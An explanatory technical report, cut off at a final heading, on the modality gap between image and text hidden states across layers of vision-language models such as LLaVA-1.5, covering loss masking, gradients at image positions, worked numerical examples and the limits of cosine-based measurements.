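# Why image and text representations separate again in the late layers of vision-language models

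## How image patches and words pass through one language model

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. A common way to build one is to start with a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and insert vectors representing the image among the word vectors, so that one network processes both. Researchers can inspect the network's internal states at every depth and compare those for pieces of the image with those for words. Some report that the two kinds of state grow more alike towards the middle of the network and separate again near the output. To judge whether this pattern exists, and to explain it, we need to know how the network works and which of its outputs are scored during training.

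### From an image to 576 vectors

Much of this research uses LLaVA, which joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*). The smaller version of its successor, LLaVA-1.5, has about 7 billion parameters and is a convenient example (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). Its encoder is CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, and its language model is Vicuna. A small two-layer network, the adapter, converts the encoder's vectors to the length the language model accepts. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32.

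Suppose the image is a photograph of a red bus and the question is "What colour is the bus?" The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it to 336 pixels a side and cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, in 24 rows of 24. The encoder processes all the patches together and outputs one vector per patch. Each vector can include information from every other patch, so the vector for a patch of red paint may already contain some information about the wheels and windows around it. The adapter then converts the 576 vectors one at a time. This step was a single matrix multiplication in the first LLaVA and became a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5.

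A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model looks up a stored vector for each token in a table. The image and text vectors then form one sequence. Typically a system prompt (standing instructions in text) comes first, then the image, then the question, as *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes. An image position is a place in this sequence that holds a patch, and a text position is one that holds a text token. The language model applies the same weights at both kinds of position.

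A patch vector has the same length as a word vector, but it does not correspond to a word. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the adapter's output has no such meaning when looked up in the vocabulary, so the patches of the bus should not be expected to arrive close to the stored vector for "bus". *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) measures the mismatch in a much larger language model. For each image vector, it reports a search of the whole vocabulary table for the entry pointing in the most similar direction, after subtracting the average entry. The best match had an average cosine similarity of 0.059, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Image and text are therefore already far apart in that model before the first block.

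### Thirty-two blocks and a running vector

Each position carries a running hidden vector through the network. At an image position this vector is the image state, and at a text position the text state. A block, or layer, consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, and each step adds an update to what is already there. Neo and colleagues write this as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

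where $h_i^{l}$ is the state at position $i$ after block $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention update and $f_i^{l}$ the feed-forward update. The final state in a 32-block model is the input vector plus 64 updates. It follows that if image and text states separate in the late layers (roughly the last quarter, so blocks 25 to 32 in this model), the late blocks must be adding different things at the two kinds of position.

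Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the states at that position and others. Each weight depends on how well a "query" from the receiving position matches a "key" from the sending one. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. In this type of language model, attention is causal, which means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by adding minus infinity to the match score of every later position, which makes its weight zero.

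When the image comes before the question, the image states cannot depend on the question. All 576 image states are identical in all 32 blocks whether the question is about the colour of the bus or the weather. Text states after the image can depend on the image in every block. In the original LLaVA training recipe, Liu and colleagues randomly put the image before or after the first question. When the image came after the question, the image states could depend on the question too.

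After the last block, the model rescales each state and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. When the model answers a question, the software uses only the scores at the last position to choose the next token. If that token is "Red", the software appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a stop token. *DV-SFT* (2026) points out that the model also outputs scores at the image positions. These scores are for text tokens, because LLaVA's vocabulary contains nothing else, and standard training does not use them.

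### Which predictions count in training

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the next-token loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. With a loss mask $m_t$, equal to 1 where a token counts and 0 where it does not, the loss on one sequence is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t} m_t \,\log p\,(x_t \mid \text{everything before } t).$$

The penalty on a token is zero if the model gave it probability 1, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The model predicts token $x_t$ from the state at position $t-1$.

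LLaVA's mask keeps only the assistant's answers and the mark that ends each one. The table shows the mask applied to the bus example, leaving out the system prompt and treating each word as one token.

| Position | What sits there | What comes next | Does the prediction count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–575 | image patches | another patch | no |
| 576 | last image patch | "What" | no |
| 577–581 | "What colour is the bus" | the next token of the question | no |
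| 582 | "?" | a marker that opens the reply | no |
| 583 | the marker that opens the reply | "Red" | yes |
| 584 | "Red" | the stop mark | yes |

The loss includes only two of the 584 predictions, those for "Red" and the stop mark. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is the average of 0.69 and 0.11, or about 0.40, regardless of which words score highest at the image positions.

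Even without the mask, the first 575 image positions could not have an ordinary target, because a patch vector follows each one and the vocabulary has no entry for it. The word "What" follows the last image position and could serve as its target, but the mask removes it. The last position would still have no target if the question came before the image, because the marker that opens the reply would still come between the last patch and the answer.

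LLaVA's training applies no direct loss to the question or to the image patches. However, Vicuna's earlier training on text scored predictions at positions holding ordinary sentences, including some much like the question, while the image positions have had no comparable training. *SQ-LLaVA* (2024) does include questions in the loss by also training the model to ask about the image, but it still sets no prediction targets for the patches themselves.

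*Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes models of this kind as trained only with a loss on answer text. Image states therefore have no target of their own, but the loss still influences them because the positions where it is computed attend to them.

### Frozen, fine-tuned and native models

LLaVA is an adapter-trained model, in which a small learned projection (the adapter) joins a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model. In the original recipe, the first of two training stages used 595,000 image-caption pairs and updated only the adapter. The second used 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images, and updated both the adapter and the language model. Some researchers skip the second stage. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained nine adapters connecting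 three encoders to three frozen language models. An automated judge gave the resulting captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a ready-made model. Frozen language models are useful for studying late-layer separation because their late blocks are identical to those of the text-only original, so training on images can change the image states only by changing the vectors that the adapter produces.

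Native multimodal models learn to predict image tokens as well as text tokens, which removes the asymmetry in the loss. This requires a separate tokenizer that turns a picture into codes from a fixed list, so that each piece of the image has a vocabulary entry as its target. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "native" for models trained this way from scratch, such as Chameleon and Emu3. It also studies Janus and VILA-U, whose loss covers both kinds of token but which start from pretrained language models. Native models differ from LLaVA in the loss, the image format and the starting weights, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the loss.

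### Apart, closer, apart again

The modality gap is the separation between the regions that image states and text states occupy at the same layer. The idea comes from models that output one vector for a whole image and one for a whole caption. *Through the LENS* (2026) credits Liang and colleagues (2022) with the observation that the two sets of vectors occupy separate regions even though a shared objective trained them. Inside a language model one can ask the same thing after every block. A simple measure, which Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, use, averages the states of each kind and takes the cosine between the averages:

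$$\text{Sim}^{(l)} = \cos\!\left(\bar{p}^{\,(l)},\ \bar{t}^{\,(l)}\right),$$

with $\bar{p}^{\,(l)}$ the mean image state and $\bar{t}^{\,(l)}$ the mean text state after block $l$. A high value means a small gap in direction. Alternatively one can scale every vector to length 1 and measure the distance between the two centres, which gives a number from 0 to 2. *MaLoRA* (2025) does this with the keys of the attention step, though the formula would work equally well on hidden states.

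Matched-pair similarity is an image's similarity to its own caption minus its average similarity to unrelated captions. A photograph of a red bus may well be closer to "a red bus" than to "a bowl of soup" even if photographs as a group stay far from sentences as a group. Matched-pair similarity can therefore change without a change in the distance between the two groups, and vice versa.

In the pattern this report explains, image and text states are far apart in the early layers, move closer together towards the middle, and move apart again in the late layers. Late re-separation is the third stage, a rise in the modality gap in the late layers after a fall in earlier ones. A model whose image and text states stay equally far apart from the first layer to the last has a modality gap but no late re-separation.

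*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model's early layers bring different kinds of input into a shared space, its middle layers compute there, and its end layers turn the result into output. This would lead us to expect some separation between image and text representations in the late layers. In their clearest case, Wu, Yu and colleagues gave Chinese text to Llama-3, a language model trained mostly on English, and applied the unembedding to its intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word, which overtook it only at the very end. The states for English and Chinese versions of the same sentence were also closer than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

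This explanation is harder to apply to images. A model processing Chinese text can turn shared content back into Chinese for its output, but LLaVA cannot produce images, so the need to restore the original form cannot explain why its late image states separate from text states. There are two other main candidates.

According to the missing-loss explanation, training scores predictions only at text positions, so nothing keeps the late image states from moving away from the region that the text states occupy.

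According to the output-specialization explanation, image and text representations separate because the text states move. Late in the network, a text state changes from encoding its context to encoding the prediction of the next token. Image states don't change in this way, so the gap widens even if they hardly move.

The missing-loss explanation is a hypothesis inferred from the form of the loss. Both explanations could be true, since image states could drift while text states specialize.

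The first and third stages are both disputed. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) finds that images and words are aligned from the first layer onwards, contrary to the first stage. Evidence against the third stage includes *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), which finds that image and text states are still converging at the final layers of models that, like LLaVA, receive image vectors at the input.

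## What the training loss can and cannot control at image positions

The missing-loss explanation depends on the claim that the training loss has little or no gradient with respect to late image states. This gradient measures how much the loss would change if we changed each entry of a state slightly and let the rest of the network respond. If it is zero, small changes to the state don't affect the loss, so training cannot correct the state directly. Part of the claim follows from the chain rule, without any experiment.

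### The gradient, block by block

Let $L$ be the number of blocks in a language model, and let $S$ be the set of positions where the loss scores a prediction. For now, we assume that $S$ contains only text positions. Let $h_i^{l}$ be the state at position $i$ after block $l$, and let $g_i^{l}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_i^{l}$.

The loss uses the final states at the positions in $S$ and nothing else. At such a position $j$, leaving out the final rescaling, the gradient is

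$$g_j^{L} = \frac{1}{|S|}\,U^{\top}\left(p_j - e_{y_j}\right),$$

where $U$ is the unembedding, $p_j$ the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e_{y_j}$ a vector with a 1 for the correct next token and 0 elsewhere. Training pushes the state against this gradient, towards the unembedding's entry for the correct word and away from the entries for words that had too much probability. At an image position $i$,

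$$g_i^{L} = 0.$$

No block comes after block $L$, so no other position can attend to the state that block $L$ outputs at an image position. The training loss also has no term for this state, so its gradient with respect to the state is exactly zero for any image and any weights.

For earlier blocks, the chain rule gives

$$g_i^{l} = \sum_{j \ge i} \left(\frac{\partial h_j^{l+1}}{\partial h_i^{l}}\right)^{\!\top} g_j^{l+1}.$$

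The term with $j = i$ passes the gradient back along the same position. The terms with $j > i$ exist only because position $j$ attends to position $i$, using a key and a value computed from $h_i^{l}$. For an image state after block $L-1$, the same-position term is zero because $g_i^{L} = 0$, so the only gradient comes from scored positions that attend to the image position in the last block.

With a single attention head, position $j$ receives the weighted average $\bar v_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$, where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight and $v_i$ is the value at position $i$. A small change in $v_i$ changes this average by $\alpha_{ji}$ times that change. A small change in the key at position $i$ changes the match score between the two positions, which moves the average by $\alpha_{ji}(v_i - \bar v_j)$ per unit of score. Both effects contain the factor $\alpha_{ji}$, so a patch that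 gets almost no attention in the last block also gets almost no gradient there.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, derive the same zero at the last block, and for the block before it they give the bound

$$\left\| g_i^{L-1} \right\| \le C \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ji} \left\| g_j^{L} \right\|,$$

where $C$ depends on the sizes of the weights and states. Further back there are more routes. The gradient can cross from a scored position to an image position in any later block, and it can pass through a question word or another patch on the way. Every route still has to cross from text to image through a key or a value at least once.

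The size of the late gradient therefore depends on how much text positions still attend to the image late in the network. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, an earlier paper by the same two authors, reports that the patches most relevant to a question get little or no attention from answer tokens in the final layers. *ViCA* (2026) let text positions attend to the image only in layers 0–1, 7–11 and 14. Performance fell by 6.5% in one test and by 0.5% on average in another, whereas blocking those same layers reduced it by 37.0%. If text positions never attended to the image after layer 14, every image state from that layer's output onwards would have a gradient of exactly zero, by the same argument as for the last block. In ordinary models they do keep attending to it, and a small effect on test scores doesn't prove that the gradient is small. But the gradient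 is plausibly weak over much more than the last block.

### A two-block example

Suppose a model has two blocks, one image position and one text position, and each state is a single number. The model has no feed-forward step or normalization. The image comes first, so the image position can attend only to itself. In both blocks, the text position gives the image an attention weight of 0.2 and itself 0.8. The value at each position is its state times a weight $w$, which is 1 in both blocks. The model predicts either "Red" or "Blue", and the probability of "Red" is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the final text state.

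Let the image state start at 1 and the text state at 0. In block 1, the image state becomes $1 + 1 = 2$ and the text state becomes $0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$. In block 2, the image state becomes $2 + 2 = 4$ and the text state becomes $0.2 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.76$. The probability of "Red" is 0.68, so the loss is 0.38 if "Red" is correct.

| Stage | Image state | Gradient at image | Text state | Gradient at text |
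|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −1.03 |
| After block 1 | 2 | −0.06 | 0.2 | −0.57 |
| After block 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.76 | −0.32 |

If we change the final image state from 4 to −400, the loss stays at 0.38. If we change the image state after block 1 from 2 to 3, the final text state rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.32, about as much as the gradient of −0.06 predicts. Of the gradient at the image input, about −0.13 comes through the image state after block 1 and about −0.11 comes from the text position's reading in block 1.

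The attention weights in this example are fixed, so the image state can affect the loss only through its value vector. In a real model, changing the image state would also change its key and hence the attention weight of 0.2. This would add a term to the gradients at the first two stages, but the gradient after block 2 would still be zero.

### When a caption follows the image directly

So far $S$ has contained only text positions, but it can also include the last image position. If a caption comes immediately after the image, that position predicts the caption's first word, and a mask that keeps the whole caption also keeps this prediction.

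In LLaVA's first training stage, which uses captioned images, the loss could apply at the last image patch if no instruction to describe the image comes between that patch and the caption. In their frozen-model experiments, Krojer and colleagues put an instruction before the caption and start the loss at the caption's first token. A text position therefore predicts that token, and the loss is not applied at any image position.

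Without an instruction, the loss would score one image position out of 576. Its gradient would pull the final state of the last patch towards words that often begin captions, whatever the patch shows. The other 575 final states would still have zero gradient, though at earlier blocks one more scored position would attend to those patches. Since the first stage updates only the adapter, the late blocks could not adapt to this extra target. The exception is therefore small, but the last image state is worth examining separately when comparing late image states.

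### How much an indirect gradient can do

Image states have only the indirect gradient, the one that comes back from losses at later positions. Language models that read only text have it too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much it matters there. They treat the shared weights $\theta$ as if each position had its own copy $\theta_i$, and write the gradient of the total loss as

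$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$. The terms with $i = j$ train a position to make its own prediction. The terms with $i < j$ train it to be useful to later ones. For image positions in LLaVA, the terms with $i = j$ are missing.

They then trained networks without the terms with $i < j$, which they call myopic training. In an artificial task, a two-layer network received a stream of random numbers. At some positions it had to output a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers, and at the others the current number. An efficient solution computes each sine when its number arrives, even though the sine doesn't help the prediction at that position. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the loss was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.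 The loss at later positions can evidently train a network to perform a computation at an earlier position, even if it doesn't help the prediction there.

Ordinary text gave a different result. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 when it could not read earlier positions at all. So at this size, most of what a text state passes on to later positions is a by-product (a "breadcrumb") of predicting its own next word. Computation specifically for later positions mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

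Image positions have no next-word prediction of their own during tuning, so tuning can't teach them "breadcrumbs", features learned for a position's own prediction that also help later ones. Everything they learn in tuning has to come from losses at later positions. Models that train only the adapter show that this can work. The adapter acts only at image positions, so without the terms with $i < j$, which carry the gradients from later losses, it would stay at its random starting point. Krojer and colleagues trained adapters this way, and frozen language models could write passable captions from the image states the adapters produced.

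An indirect gradient also has to reach the right patch. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, studied this in models for controlling robots, which they trained to predict how the features of a camera image would change. They made the prediction either at the image positions themselves or at extra positions that read the image through attention. If $\ell_i$ is the error for region $i$, $u_i$ its gradient at the position making the prediction, and $v_j$ the image vector at position $j$, then

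$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial v_j} =
\begin{cases}
\delta_{ij}\,u_i + (J^{F}_{ij})^{\top} u_i & \text{prediction at image positions,}\\[2pt]
(J^{A}_{ij})^{\top} u_i & \text{prediction at extra positions.}
\end{cases}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and the $J$ terms collect the effects of the blocks in between. Only the losses on predictions at image positions have a direct path back to the patch at the same position. The losses on LLaVA's answer words, like those at the extra positions, reach the image only through attention.

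Before training, 67% of the gradient from a region's error went to that same region in the direct setup, compared with 6.2% in the indirect setup, which is chance level with 16 regions. After training, a linear readout of the image states predicted the robot's upcoming actions fairly well in the direct setup ($R^2$ of 0.61, for object positions unlike those used to fit the readout) and not at all in the indirect one (−0.03).

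The indirect route did better when Kim and colleagues gave each extra position a fixed offset from its patch and used features from a frozen pretrained encoder as the target. The two setups then had nearly the same forecast quality, 48.6% and 48.9%. These were small forecasting models with no word prediction, so the numbers don't carry over to LLaVA. The mechanism probably does, so the loss from a wrong answer about the bus's colour can correct the states of the bus patches only to the extent that it reaches them through attention.

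### Why late image states are not arbitrary

It is tempting to conclude that late image states are unconstrained, but there are several problems with this word.

In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the loss gradient at image positions is exactly zero only at the output of the last block, which is one of 32 states. Late re-separation is supposed to extend over several blocks. If the gap starts to widen after block 26, the zero gradient cannot be the reason, and the missing-loss explanation depends on the weaker claim that the gradient is small in those blocks.

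The loss depends on the direction of an image state after block $L-1$ but not on its length. In models of this type, each block first rescales a state to a standard length, and its attention and feed-forward steps use only the rescaled version. Doubling the state's length therefore changes neither its key nor its value in the last block, and the loss stays the same. In symbols, $h_i^{L-1} \cdot g_i^{L-1} = 0$, ignoring a tiny constant in the rescaling. In earlier blocks, length matters indirectly because later updates turn a long state less than a short one. An update of length 1 at a right angle turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 10 by only about 6.

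*The Unseen Bias* (2025), which is about models whose image and text states differ greatly in length, includes a theorem on what such turning does to similarity. If a block turns an image state by an angle $\theta_{\text{vis}}$ and a text state by $\theta_{\text{txt}}$, each in a random direction, the expected cosine between them after the block is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\Theta^{(l+1)}\right] = \cos\theta_{\text{vis}}\,\cos\theta_{\text{txt}}\,\cos\Theta^{(l)}.$$

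If the image and text states each turn 20 degrees in a random direction at every block, the expected cosine between them falls from 0.80 to 0.49 after four blocks. If only the text state turns, it falls to 0.62. We therefore can't tell from a falling cosine which state moved. Random turns also can't describe a whole network, because they never raise the expected cosine, and several studies find that image and text states first grow more alike.

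Judging from the mathematics alone, I think we could easily miss the biggest problem if we looked only at gradients with respect to states.

Image and text positions share their weights, so training can change an image state even when that state receives no gradient. In the two-block example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ in block 2 is −0.18, and it comes entirely from the text position. One training step with a learning rate of 1 raises $w$ from 1 to 1.18. This moves the final image state from 4 to 4.36, although the gradient at that state is zero.

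Kim and colleagues tested this effect by blocking the gradient from the extra positions before it reached the image states. When the image positions shared weights with the extra positions, the readout of upcoming actions was as good with the gradient blocked (0.580) as with it unblocked (0.579), but the readout of object position fell from 0.53 to 0.44.

In LLaVA, the late blocks also apply transformations learned from ordinary text to every state they receive, including image states. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how strong this influence is by replacing the image vectors in 13 models with noise of the same scale. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but a standard measure of alignment, the cosine of the smallest angle between the spaces that image and text states span, hardly changed. It approached 1 in the deep layers for both images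 and noise. The study attributes this high similarity to the shared weights.

Some evidence also suggests that late image states keep meaningful content. *DV-SFT* notes that the highest-scoring words at an image position often describe its patch, even in models whose training loss did not require this. In a small experiment on pictures of dogs, *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) found structure in deep image states that related to both pictures and words, although these states had never attended to the text.

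The last block still updates the image positions, even though it receives no gradient there. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 blocks, the length of the feed-forward update at image positions jumped from about 100 to about 400 in the final block. No later step uses the result. The most likely reason for the jump is that the block applies the same large transformation to image positions that it learned for text.

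When the language model is frozen, training cannot change its late blocks, because it updates only the adapter. If image and text states separate late in such a model, the original language model's blocks are already separating them. This separation does not always happen. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, where the language model is frozen, the cosine similarity between the mean image state and the mean text state rises to 0.46 by layer 12 and to 0.91 at layer 77, the last. The adapter was presumably trained with a loss on text only. If so, the lack of a loss at image positions is not enough to cause late re-separation, at least by this measure and on the 18 images tested.

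### From a missing gradient to a separation

Nobody seems to have stated the missing-loss explanation of late re-separation outright, and it does not fully follow from the gradient result. A zero gradient leaves a state free to move, but does not explain why it would move or in which direction.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki make the closest published argument, which is that next-token training leaves image states free to drift away from the content of their patches. But they describe earlier work as showing a drift towards representations dominated by language, which is roughly the opposite of moving away from text. Weak supervision at image positions is compatible with drift in either direction.

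The missing-loss explanation also has to account for the middle layers, where image and text representations are similar. Wu, Yu and colleagues point out in their work on the semantic hub that models of this kind have no loss term that rewards this similarity. The similarity they measured emerged from next-token training alone. The explanation therefore has to assume that the indirect gradient keeps image states near text in the middle layers, and that they separate later because it weakens. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the absence of a loss at image positions is not enough to explain the difference between layers, because it is the same at every depth.

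### Question words as a control

Comparing image patches with question words could test the hypothesis. LLaVA's loss mask excludes both, so their final states receive zero gradient during tuning, but the language model's pretraining did score predictions at text positions like those of the question words.

If a missing loss during tuning is enough to cause drift, the late-layer states of question words should move away from those of answer words, as those of image patches do. Measuring both distances would test this. If question words stay close to answer words while the patches separate, the tuning mask cannot be the whole explanation. The patches might still separate because no stage of training ever scored them, whereas pretraining had already fixed the behaviour of question words.

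The control is imperfect because answers use question words differently from image patches. *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked generated tokens from attending to the image and found that the model could still name prominent objects and describe basic spatial relations, using image information already stored at the question words. When it blocked the question words from attending to the image, the model stopped giving meaningful responses. Question words may therefore get a stronger indirect gradient than most patches. A fairer comparison would match words and patches by how much attention they get from answer words in the late blocks. It would also exclude the last token before the answer, because the loss does score the prediction made there.

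### Where the two explanations disagree

Both explanations predict a growing modality gap, so observing one doesn't favor either. Replacing late image states with earlier ones also does little to distinguish the explanations. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that image states were largely interchangeable across layers once they had settled. We would expect this result if text positions rarely use image states in late layers, whatever causes the gap. The following observations would be more informative.

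| Observation | Missing loss predicts | Output specialization predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Which states leave the region they shared in the middle layers | Mainly image states | Mainly text states |
| Where the gap begins to widen | Where text positions largely stop reading the image | Where text states begin to encode the next token |
| Late states of question words | They move away from answer words, unless pretraining prevents it | They move with answer words, because pretraining taught both to predict |
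| What late image states encode | Less and less about the patch, or nothing consistent | Much the same as in the middle layers |
| Frozen and fine-tuned language models | A wider gap after fine-tuning, which lets the late blocks change | A similar gap in both |
| The same text without an image | No particular late movement of text states | The same late movement of text states |
| Native models, which also predict image tokens | A smaller late gap | A gap that remains or grows, as image and text states turn into predictions of different tokens |

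The most direct test of the missing-loss explanation would be to add a loss at image positions to a model like LLaVA. If the target is image codes, as in native models, the missing-loss explanation predicts that the gap will shrink. Output specialization predicts that it will remain, because image and text states are then trained to predict different kinds of output. If the target is instead a word that describes the patch, training also moves image states toward the unembedding's entries for words, so the gap could shrink under either explanation.

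## Measurements of the distance between image and text states, layer by layer

Published measurements give surprisingly little support to the assumption behind both explanations, that image and text states separate in the late layers. Five studies track both kinds of state across a network's layers, and none reports that the distance between the two groups shrinks towards the middle and grows again near the output. Two report that image and text states keep becoming more alike into the deep layers. The closest results to late re-separation are a growing difference between the words that the logit lens predicts from image states and those it predicts from text states, and plots in which both kinds of state scatter towards the last layers.

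Cosine similarity is the most common measure, but it can rise while the image and text states move apart, so a rise in the late layers is weaker evidence against re-separation than it seems.

### How a cosine can mislead

Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of several thousand. At a middle layer, the image state is (1, 0) and the text state is (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between them is 0.8. By the last layer, the text state has moved to (0, 1) and the image state hasn't changed, so the cosine is 0. The cosine would also be 0 if the text state had stayed at (0.8, 0.6) and the image state had moved to (0.6, −0.8). A plot of cosine against depth would therefore look the same whichever state moved.

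| Change since the middle layer | Image state | Text state | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Text moves | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| Image moves | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| Both shift by (3, 3) | (4, 3) | (3.8, 3.6) | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Text moves and both shift by (3, 3) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 1.41 |

In the bottom row, the states end up more than twice as far apart as at the start, but the cosine rises from 0.80 to 0.96 because both have gained the same large vector. A shared offset can therefore hide a separation. Conversely, if late blocks removed an offset that earlier blocks had added, the cosine would fall as if the states had separated, even though their positions relative to each other had not changed.

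Real hidden states have a shared component. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* treats each word's state as the sum of a part common to all words and a part specific to that word, and notes that the common part dominates the cosine similarity unless it is removed. Late blocks may add such a component at both image and text positions, which would explain why noise looked as well aligned with text as real images did in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

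We can correct for the shared component by subtracting it first, but the result depends heavily on what we subtract. If we subtract the average of all the states at a layer, the image average and the text average end up on opposite sides of zero, and the cosine between them is −1 whatever the size of the gap. If we subtract a separate baseline from each kind of state, most of the gap disappears. The second approach can show whether a picture of an apple resembles the word "apple", but not whether pictures as a group are far from words as a group.

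Centroid distance, the distance between the two group averages, doesn't change when every state shifts by the same vector. However, it grows when all the states get longer, as they tend to do with depth. Scaling every state to length 1 beforehand solves this problem but brings back the offset. In the bottom row of the table, scaling reduces the distance from 1.41 to 0.28. A better measure would divide the raw distance by the spread within the groups:

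$$R^{(l)} = \frac{\left\| \bar p^{\,(l)} - \bar t^{\,(l)} \right\|}{\sqrt{\left(s_p^{(l)}\right)^2 + \left(s_t^{(l)}\right)^2}},$$

where $\bar p^{\,(l)}$ and $\bar t^{\,(l)}$ are the average image and text states after block $l$, and $s_p^{(l)}$ and $s_t^{(l)}$ are the root-mean-square distances of the states from their own group's average. Neither a shared shift nor a common change of scale affects $R$. It can fall because the groups spread out as well as because their centres approach each other, so one would want to see the top and bottom of the fraction separately. The five studies rely on other measures.

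### Separate cones, but more alike with depth

Shukor and Cord compared image and text states most thoroughly, using models built around Vicuna-7B, the 32-layer language model in LLaVA-1.5. For their single-task models, they kept Vicuna frozen and trained a separate adapter for each dataset of images, videos or sounds, with at most ten vectors per input. Their multitask models were LLaVA-1.5 and three variants of it, each of which used one adapter for many image datasets.

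Image states pointed in similar directions to one another, as did text states, but the two groups pointed in different directions. The cosine between the average image state and the average text state was about 0.10 in the single-task models and about 0.15 in the LLaVA variant that Shukor and Cord studied most closely, which had a frozen language model and a transformer adapter. A two-dimensional plot of the states after layer 24 still showed separate clusters. Shukor and Cord describe the two regions as different narrow cones. In the single-task models, image, video and audio states also occupied different cones from one another. Each type had its own adapter, so a separate cone may be due as much to the adapter as to the images.

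This is good evidence for a modality gap, but not for one that reopens. As for the trend with depth, Shukor and Cord report growing similarity. Their main measure for this purpose is the best-match cosine, the highest cosine between any image state and any text state in an example:

$$\text{MaxSim}^{(l)} = \max_{i,j}\ \cos\!\left(p_i^{(l)},\, t_j^{(l)}\right).$$

The similarity between image and text states, averaged over examples, rose most in the middle blocks and was highest in the deep layers. The cosine similarity between the average image state and the average text state also rose with depth, as did the median cosine similarity over pairs of image and text states. In the single-task models, the mean and minimum over all pairs did not rise, and Shukor and Cord infer that some image states do not align with text.

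The best match, which is the highest cosine between any patch and any text token, can be high even when the image and text states are far apart on average. Suppose nine patches have the state (1, 0), a tenth has (0, 1), and every text token has (0, 1). The best match is 1, but the average image state is (0.9, 0.1), and its cosine with the average text state is only 0.11. In LLaVA-1.5, with 576 patches and a caption of ten tokens, the best match is the highest of 5,760 cosines. It could rise in the late layers because one patch came to resemble one token, even if the other 575 patches moved away from the text. The rise in the cosine of averages is therefore stronger evidence against late re-separation than the rise in the best match, although a shared offset could have produced it.

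Averaging also has a weakness, because a few very long states can determine the direction of the average. Nine states at (1, 0) and one at (0, 100) have an average of (0.9, 10), which points in nearly the same direction as the tenth state. Shukor and Cord found such long states, mostly at tokens that mark the start of the text or separate its parts. In the LLaVA variants, they occurred mainly in the system prompt, which Shukor and Cord left out of the analysis.

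They also compared the image and text vectors that a block computes while producing its update. These were much more alike than the running vectors, with a cosine of 0.45 in the single-task models and 0.58 in the LLaVA variant, and were most alike directly after the attention step. They interpret this to mean that image and text states start far apart and each block adds a small update that moves the two cones towards each other. The attention step may produce some of this similarity because a caption word that follows the image and a patch near the end of the image both receive weighted averages of vectors from many of the same patches, so their updates tend to point in similar directions.

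Shukor and Cord compared LLaVA-1.5, whose language model Liu and colleagues fine-tuned, with an otherwise equivalent variant whose language model was frozen. Image and text states were more similar in the fine-tuned model. The missing-loss explanation predicts the reverse, that fine-tuning widens the gap in the late layers. But the comparison covers similarity across the layers in general, and Shukor and Cord don't single out the late ones.

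### Merging clusters, and vectors that never merge

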